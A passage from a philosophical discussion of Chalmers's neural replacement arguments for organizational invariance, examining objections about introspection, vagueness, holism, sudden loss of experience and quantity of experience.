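Hawthorne also raises a problem about rationality. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers suggests that people's evidence about their experience is the experience itself. Hawthorne points out that Twin Fred would then be wildly irrational, because his beliefs would not fit his evidence, and finds this implausible. By the same reasoning, Joe would be irrational too, since he has evidence of pink but believes that he sees red. But the noticing premise covers only rational beings, so Joe would no longer be a counterexample to it. Chalmers can avoid this by using "rational" in a narrower sense, for someone who reasons well from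 one belief to the next. He describes Joe in roughly this way when he says that the connections between Joe's beliefs are not unusually poor.

Hawthorne uses the example against a view that Chalmers holds, but he shares some of Chalmers's doubts about the example. He says it is far from clear that a person could undergo radical changes in experience and sincerely compare those experiences yet miss the changes. Twin Fred is an even stranger case than Joe, because he doesn't differ physically from Fred at all. Chalmers thinks such a person is logically possible but could not exist under the actual laws of nature.

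### Three different charges

Critics often say that the replacement arguments beg the question, but the objections above make three separate charges:

| Charge | What the critic has to show | How Chalmers could answer |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is circular | One of its premises already assumes that organization determines experience | State the premise without that assumption |
| The argument has no force for doubters | Anyone with good reason to doubt that Robot is conscious has similar reason to doubt the premise | Find support for the premise that such a person would accept |
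| The premise is false | Rational, attentive people can be wrong about nearly all of their experience | Show that the supposed examples involve inattention or faulty reasoning |

Block's complaint about pathology is that the argument is circular, and Chalmers can probably answer it by rewording the premise. Lamme's theory bears on whether the premise is false, which is partly an experimental question. The audience problem concerns the argument's force, and a new experiment on someone like Joe could not settle it, because he would say the same thing either way. Greenberg (1998), in *On Chalmers' "principle of organizational invariance" and his "dancing qualia"*, holds that Chalmers's principle makes sense and may be true, but that the two thought experiments fail to support it.

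I think Greenberg's verdict is too harsh, because people doubt that Robot is conscious for different reasons. Some have a worked-out theory on which experience is a biological process that introspection tracks only indirectly. They already expect someone like Joe to be wrong, so learning about him should not change their minds. Others just have a vague suspicion that silicon is the wrong material. They may never have considered what that implies about a half-replaced brain, and they may find Joe harder to believe in than a conscious Robot. The argument gives them a reason to reconsider. Udell and Schwitzgebel similarly think the Chip Test could be useful to theorists with the right background views.

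### The cost of doubting introspection

Defenders of the premise can also argue that rejecting it requires a more complicated theory. Chalmers's account covers the whole replacement series with one rule, that every system has the experience it thinks it has. An opponent needs one account for Chalmers, who is right about his experience, and another for Joe, who reaches the same judgments in the same way and is wrong. Schwitzgebel concedes that treating all the systems alike would be more elegant in some respects, but he replies that the intended reader suspects that nature is inelegant in just this way. That suspicion is not evidence, however, and when two theories fit all the observations, scientists normally prefer the one with fewer exceptions. This gives the reader some reason to lean toward Chalmers, although it is much weaker than showing that Joe could not exist.

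Doubts about Joe could also extend to everyone else. Schwitzgebel explains Joe's error by saying that Joe's introspection gets the same signals as before, whatever has happened to his experience. The same would be true of any change in an ordinary brain that didn't affect those signals, which is why Chalmers warns that everyone's qualia might already be dancing.

Opponents can name a biological property that ordinary brains keep and Joe's is losing. They can also say that the mere possibility of error does not rule out knowledge. Hawthorne makes this point about Twin Fred. Fred may not know that the two sides of his visual field match, because someone has given him a reason to worry, but the rest of us have had no such warning. Similarly, a person looking at a tree on an ordinary walk knows it is green, even though a device could be changing the light.

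These replies protect trust in ordinary introspection, but each has a weakness. Naming a property requires a specific biological theory, so someone who merely suspects that silicon might be the wrong material can't use that reply. The point about knowledge explains why people can ignore a remote possibility, but gives no reason to think that changing materials makes the possibility less remote. An opponent who wants to avoid these problems could keep the noticing premise and deny that Joe is a clear case of a conscious subject, as Mogensen does.

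### The Copernican argument

Schwitzgebel rejects Chalmers's argument but agrees that consciousness probably does not require neurons like ours. *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025) sets out his own argument, developed with Jeremy Pober. He calls it Copernican because it assumes that humans do not occupy a special place in the universe. Unlike Chalmers's argument, it does not depend on anyone's introspection during surgery.

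The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies and at least a thousand billion billion stars, so other complex species have probably evolved somewhere. Suppose a thousand of them build societies, use sophisticated language and carry out projects that take years of cooperation. They are unlikely to all share the fine details of human biology. If only beings with those details were conscious, humans would be among a lucky few. Schwitzgebel imagines a visitor with a consciousness detector who tests one of these species after another and finds nothing until the detector responds to humans. The visitor would think something extraordinary had happened on Earth. Schwitzgebel thinks that without evidence that humans are extraordinary in this way, we should assume they are not, and that many of the other species are conscious too.

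This argument supports a weaker conclusion than organizational invariance. It suggests that some differences in material do not prevent consciousness, but it does not show that an isomorph's experiences would match the original's, or even that silicon chips could support any experience. Schwitzgebel notes in his 2026 manuscript that evolution might always produce bodies that share some crucial feature that chips lack. He also thinks that a neutral observer could reasonably be more skeptical of machines that people designed to imitate conscious beings. Robot is an unusual case because its makers copied the organization of a human brain as well as human behavior.

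## Whether experience could end without fading

The noticing premise counts against absent qualia only if someone in the replacement series has dim experiences and takes them for vivid ones. If experience stayed vivid up to some point and then stopped, there would be no such person. Chalmers therefore also needs the gradual change premise.

### The heap

A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap. Anyone who accepts both claims and applies the second 999,999 times must conclude that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers call this the heap paradox and call arguments of this form sorites arguments, after the Greek word for heap.

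*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents the replacement argument in the same form. It argues that replacing one neuron with an equivalent chip is a negligible change, so the person's experience stays the same. If the step is repeated until no neurons are left, the resulting silicon brain must be conscious too. If that were the whole argument, it would prove little, because similar reasoning would show that losing hairs one at a time could never make anyone bald.

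Chalmers denies that his argument is a sorites argument. Sorites arguments get their force by ignoring the unclear cases between heaps and non-heaps, whereas he allows that experience might dwindle by degrees. He rejects the intermediate cases because someone like Joe would be wrong about nearly everything he was feeling. As Mogensen points out, Chalmers never assumes that a single neuron cannot make the difference between some experience and none. One more chip might end an experience that was already extremely faint, and Chalmers denies only that it could end one that was still vivid.

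### The case against sudden loss

Chalmers objects that any threshold for sudden loss would be arbitrary. Experience might stop when half the neurons were left, or a quarter, but there is no reason to pick one figure over another. Surgeons could also replace the critical neuron a piece at a time, so that only a few molecules would separate a subject enjoying a colorful basketball game from one who felt nothing.

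Chalmers also objects that sudden loss would require a natural law unlike any known fundamental law. In the known laws, he says, one quantity depends on another without jumps, so the change in one can be made as small as you like by making a small enough change in the other. Gravity, for example, weakens smoothly with distance. A law of sudden loss would instead take experience from vivid to nothing when a single neuron was replaced.

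Some ordinary events, such as water freezing or a beam snapping, seem to happen in a single jump. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, notes that close inspection shows intermediate states in these changes too. Chalmers says the same about systems in which a tiny cause has a large effect. Their behavior results from many smooth dependencies, which cannot add up to a jump, so losing experience in this way would be a very steep fade.

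Nature contains some sharp divisions. Schwitzgebel gives the example of the electron in a hydrogen atom, which, leaving aside superpositions, is either in its lowest orbital or not. An opponent of Chalmers could use this example if experience depended on a similar quantum property, but most biological theories connect experience to the activity of large numbers of cells.

Chalmers finds it bizarre that swapping the critical neuron and its chip back and forth could make a whole field of experience blink on and off. Mogensen replies that experience may already be blinking. Some researchers think that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, with gaps that people do not notice. Mogensen cites VanRullen (2016) and Herzog and colleagues (2020) as evidence that this hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously.

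The apparent lack of gaps in experience is weak evidence against frames. In *Consciousness & Continuity*, Lee argues that introspection cannot tell us whether a seemingly smooth experience, such as hearing a pitch rise gradually, is truly continuous or moves in steps from each value to the very next, because both would seem smooth. He adds that the structure of an experience is a separate matter from the timing of the brain processes behind it. A series of separate brain events might therefore produce an experience of unbroken change.

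The frames hypothesis makes the blinking less bizarre, but it does not explain why experience would depend on one particular neuron. Gaps between frames would presumably follow some rhythm in the brain's activity, whereas replacing a neuron with its chip does not change any signals.

### The bronze statue

Mogensen argues that experience could disappear along the series without fading and without stopping at any particular step. He compares the series to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, while keeping its shape. At the start there is definitely a bronze of Aristotle, and at the end there definitely is not. Somewhere in between, it is indeterminate whether there is one, because the word "bronze" has no exact boundary. But the statue never becomes a bronze of Plato or a fainter bronze of Aristotle.

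Mogensen applies this to a biological theory on which an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity, much as water is a particular substance. When Chalmers watches the game, his vivid experience is one such pattern. The chips keep the pattern the same, so no system in the series has the pattern that would be an experience of pale uniforms. The only thing that changes is how clearly the pattern counts as *brain* activity. Midway through the series, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other.

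On many accounts of vagueness, a statement about an unclear case is neither true nor false. If a man's hair is thinning, for example, "he is bald" may be neither. On some accounts, such statements can also be more or less true. One approach is to consider every reasonable place to draw an exact line between, say, bald and not bald. A statement is true if it holds wherever we draw the line, false if it holds nowhere, and otherwise neither. A statement is truer if it holds for more of these lines.

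Suppose, to use invented numbers, that activity counts as brain activity if at least some minimum percentage of the working parts are neurons, and that any whole number from 31 to 70 is a reasonable minimum. This gives 40 possible lines:

| Neurons left | "The subject has the original vivid experience" | "The subject has a dim experience" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | True | False |
| 60 percent | Neither, but holds on 30 of the 40 lines | False |
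| 50 percent | Neither, but holds on 20 | False |
| 40 percent | Neither, but holds on 10 | False |
| 20 percent | False | False |

The claim that experience stops as the neurons fall from 50 to 49 percent holds only if we put the minimum at exactly 50 percent. That is just one of the 40 places where we could draw the line, so the claim is not true. The same goes for every other step in the unclear range.

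Joe is no longer a counterexample to the noticing premise, because wherever we draw the line between being conscious and not, he either sees bright uniforms and is right about them, or has no experience, like Robot. Joe will still insist that he is definitely conscious, but Mogensen sees no problem with this, since Robot says the same. Chalmers bases the noticing premise on what people have observed about conscious beings, and no one has observed how well a being judges its experience when it is indeterminate whether it has any.

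Mogensen acknowledges that this account has an awkward consequence. Wherever we draw the line, experience stops at some step, so the statement "there is a step at which experience stops" is true, even though it is not true of any particular step that experience stops there.

A critic might also doubt that Joe is like the statue. Once we know exactly how much bronze and gold the statue contains, the only thing left to settle is how to use the word "bronze". But even when we know how many of Joe's neurons are left, whether his head hurts still seems to be a real question.

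### Whether consciousness has borderline cases

Simon defends the idea behind this doubt in *Vagueness and Zombies*. He compares experience to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives off any light at all. Experience can likewise be more or less intense, but he thinks that at any given moment a creature either has some or has none.

His argument starts from the claim that any borderline case of a vague word must have a description that would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. "Five feet ten" is such a description for "tall" in some contexts. He argues that no description could show this for "conscious". We can conceive of a zombie that fits any purely physical description and definitely feels nothing, so such a description cannot show that a case is borderline. Descriptions that mention experience also fail. As Schwitzgebel explains the point, even a description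 of someone slowly falling asleep is compatible with a sharp cutoff.

Michael Tye, who also used history to explain which systems are conscious, agrees that we cannot conceive of a borderline case of consciousness. But he also thinks that any physical basis for consciousness would come in degrees. According to a review of his 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he resolves the conflict by adopting a form of panpsychism. On his view, all basic particles of matter have a simple kind of consciousness, which has no content and no borderline cases. A larger system gains this consciousness when its particles form representations that are ready to guide action and thought. The reviewer objects that, as Tye admits, it can be vague whether particles are arranged in this way, so Tye faces the same problem of an arbitrary line.

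Schwitzgebel argues that borderline cases of consciousness must exist. The only alternatives are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that a sharp line separates conscious systems from unconscious ones. He thinks most people who accept a broadly scientific view of consciousness should reject the first two. A sharp line is hard to defend because nearly every proposed basis for consciousness comes in degrees, including how widely the brain shares information and how flexibly an animal learns.

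Schwitzgebel considers the view that consciousness starts as a tiny glimmer at a sharp line. He calls it the Luminous Penny View, because having one cent is very close to having nothing but is still having money. He objects that it is hard to find anything with only a glimmer of experience. A lizard, for example, has complex eyesight, so if it is conscious at all, it probably experiences much more than a gray dot. This is also a difficulty for Chalmers's picture of fading, in which experience becomes extremely faint before it disappears.

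Schwitzgebel thinks borderline cases seem inconceivable only because we try to imagine what such a state would be like, which is impossible when there isn't definitely anything it is like. He compares this to a student who rejects imaginary numbers because nobody can count 3*i* sheep. He replies to Simon that our concept of consciousness may be incomplete. People in 1500 used the words "gold" and "alive" successfully without understanding where their boundaries lay.

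His argument makes it reasonable to think that consciousness has borderline cases, but not that Joe is one of them. If experience depends on functional organization, then Joe is as clearly conscious as Chalmers, because every system in the series has the same organization. But Mogensen does not need to show that Joe is a borderline case, because he is defending biological theories against an argument meant to make them implausible. He adds that insisting experience has no borderline cases comes close to begging the question against someone who already thinks experience is a kind of brain activity, since what counts as brain activity is obviously vague.

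### A sentence in fainter and fainter pencil

Mogensen has another reply that does not depend on borderline consciousness. Philosophers called epistemicists think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On this view, there is one particular grain whose removal stops a pile from being a heap. If experience is brain activity, installing one particular chip must likewise end it, and the experience may be vivid until then.

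Mogensen argues that experience ending without fading would be less mysterious than Chalmers suggests. Suppose someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly down a page, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no readable mark. The writing fades, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow through the last readable sentence, after which there is no description at all.

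Experiences also represent things, such as the yellow of a player's uniform, and the experience of yellow is presumably not itself yellow. So whatever carries the representation could degrade while the uniform still looked just as bright. Joe would not notice, because people mostly learn about their experiences by attending to what those experiences represent. For example, someone who tries to focus on her experience of a blue sky usually ends up focusing on the blue of the sky.

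This reply is harder to apply to Joe's headache. If the headache hurts as much as ever, it is unclear how the experience has degraded, apart from having fewer neurons behind it. If it hurts less, Joe is wrong when he complains that it is throbbing. Mogensen can say that the headache hurts as much as ever and that only the material behind the pain has changed. But then the person's experience stays exactly the same until the critical chip goes in.

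The reply also works better for some opponents of organizational invariance than for others. If experience is a kind of brain activity, it ends at the critical neuron because that activity ends there, and no special law is needed to switch it off. But property dualists think experience is something beyond brain activity, connected to the brain by laws of nature. A property dualist who thinks silicon feels nothing would still need a law with a sudden break in it, and Chalmers's objection to such laws would apply.

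### Replacing only the visual neurons

Both of Mogensen's replies assume that all parts of an experience are present or absent together. He tests this assumption on the series in which chips replace all the visual neurons before any others. If Joe then saw nothing but still heard the crowd, he would be definitely conscious and badly wrong when he praised the uniforms, so the fading qualia argument would work after all.

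Mogensen avoids this result by appealing to holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, the brain activity behind Joe's headache is painful only as part of a larger pattern of activity across many brain regions, which also underlies what he sees and hears. If the larger pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has the entire original experience, including the bright uniforms. If it does not, he has none of it. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he has even the headache.

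This does not imply that people blinded by brain damage feel nothing. Their remaining neurons form a complete pattern without visual information, and that pattern is clearly brain activity. Joe's pattern, by contrast, includes visual information supplied by chips.

But holism has a strange consequence. Suppose a patient with a headache loses all her visual neurons. She is now blind, but she is still definitely in pain. Surgeons then give her chips that do everything the lost neurons did. If those neurons made up a large enough share of the whole pattern, it is now indeterminate whether she is in pain, although no one has touched the neurons that encode the pain. A holist can reply that any realistic implant would be too small to have this effect, but the result for a large one is still hard to believe.

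There are also good reasons to accept holism. It explains why the sights, sounds and pains a person has at one time belong to a single overall experience. It also fits theories in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. Chalmers accepts holism, with some reservations.

Mogensen uses this to pose a dilemma for defenders of the fading qualia argument. If they accept holism, as Chalmers does, a biological theorist can answer the argument in the way Mogensen describes. If they reject holism, their reasons may also undermine the argument. One of the best reasons is the evidence for local theories such as Victor Lamme's, and these theories cast doubt on the noticing premise.

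Mogensen allows that a defender might be able to reject holism. The philosopher Geoffrey Lee has argued against holism without relying on a local theory, though Mogensen thinks his own version is weak enough to survive Lee's argument. A defender could also reject holism because of what it implies about the patient with the headache. Doing so would not beg the question against biological theories, which, as Mogensen says, do not have to be holistic.

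### An equation for sudden loss

Miguel Ángel Sebastián, who argued that panpsychists should reject organizational invariance, has also defended the possibility that experience could end suddenly. In *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, Sebastián and Martínez (2024) say that philosophers too readily assume that an abrupt change must have an abrupt cause. They accept that a system governed by a smooth equation cannot jump from one state to another in an instant, but say we are often more interested in the state where the system settles, which can change abruptly. For example, if you push a glass slowly toward the edge of a table, it stays upright until one more tiny push sends it to the floor.

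They illustrate this with an equation that Mogensen reproduces:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

Here *H* is the vividness of a person's experience, dH/dt is how fast the vividness is changing, and *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons. *L* can be negative, which just means that fewer neurons are left.

Vividness stays constant when the right-hand side is zero. This is always the case when *H* is zero. It is also the case when L + H² − H⁴ = 0, which gives

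H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2.

The plus sign gives a stable level, to which vividness returns after a small disturbance, and the minus sign gives a tipping level, below which vividness falls to zero.

| *L* | Stable level of vividness | Tipping level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.26 | Only zero | None |

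As surgeons replace neurons, vividness declines slowly from 1 to about 0.71, where the two levels meet. With any fewer neurons, 1 + 4L is negative and has no real square root, so vividness can settle only at zero.

This fits Chalmers's setup quite well, because he compares separate systems rather than following one patient. If each system has had time to settle, none has a vividness between zero and 0.71. A subject at 0.71 who described the colors as fully vivid would be exaggerating, but much less than Joe does.

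Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness follows an equation like this. They say only that we should not rule this out. He also points out that vividness still passes through every value on its way to zero, and that we cannot say whether this happens quickly or slowly without further assumptions.

Under this equation, the fall could begin very slowly. If *L* is −0.26 and vividness starts at 0.71, vividness initially falls at a rate of about 0.007 per unit of time. If *L* is −0.2501, just past the edge, the initial rate is a hundred times slower. Replacing one neuron out of a hundred billion would take *L* past the edge by far less than that. The equation does not set the length of a unit of time, but however long the fall lasted, anyone going through it would be like Joe, having dimmer and dimmer experiences while insisting that nothing had changed.

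Sebastián and Martínez could answer that the stability of vividness is what matters, since stability does change abruptly. Mogensen replies that stability is not a quantity like vividness, so an abrupt change in it does not conflict with what Chalmers says about natural laws. The presence of experience also cannot depend on stability, because someone whose vividness is 0.3 and falling is still having an experience.

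Using the equation for the replacement series raises a further problem. When *L* is −0.10, vividness can settle at either 0.94 or zero, depending on where it started. Two subjects could therefore have the same mixture of neurons and chips, all firing in the same way, yet one would see bright colors and the other would feel nothing. The glass has an obvious physical difference between standing on the table and lying on the floor, but it is hard to say what the physical difference between the two subjects would be.

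*A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of sudden change in a system's stable states, called a bifurcation, to explain brain activity that accompanies conscious access. In a model like this, the brain's activity changes along with its stable states. In Chalmers's series, however, the pattern of activity stays the same throughout, so a change in activity cannot explain why experience would collapse.

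### Less experience of the same quality

Joe might also have a smaller amount of experience than Chalmers without his experience being dimmer. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in identical states would have two experiences rather than share one. If so, copying a brain in severe pain would double the amount of pain, although the pain would feel the same in each brain.

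Bostrom then considers computers that have unreliable components or that do only some of their work in parallel. He argues that in some of these cases there could be a fractional number of experiences, such as one and a half, all with exactly the same quality. He thinks this affects what we should conclude from neural replacement. As Mogensen describes the suggestion, Joe's experience has the same quality as Chalmers's, but there is less of it. Joe would then be right that the uniforms look bright and that his head is throbbing.

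This would explain how experience could diminish without Joe being wrong about it, but it does not settle whether Robot has any experience. Mogensen points out that if reducing the quantity always preserves the quality, Robot is conscious too, as Chalmers claims. If it preserves the quality only until the last neuron is replaced, a vivid experience suddenly disappears, and Bostrom does not dispute Chalmers's case against sudden loss.

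A defender of absent qualia could reply that the last step would be small. If the quantity of experience were proportional to the number of neurons left, the last of a hundred billion neurons would account for only a hundred-billionth of an experience. The quantity would then shrink smoothly to zero, and no natural law would have to be discontinuous. But the defender would still have to explain why replacing neurons with silicon reduces the quantity at all. Bostrom's fractional quantities of experience come from unreliable parts and from doing less work in parallel, whereas Robot's chips are as reliable as neurons and all work at once.
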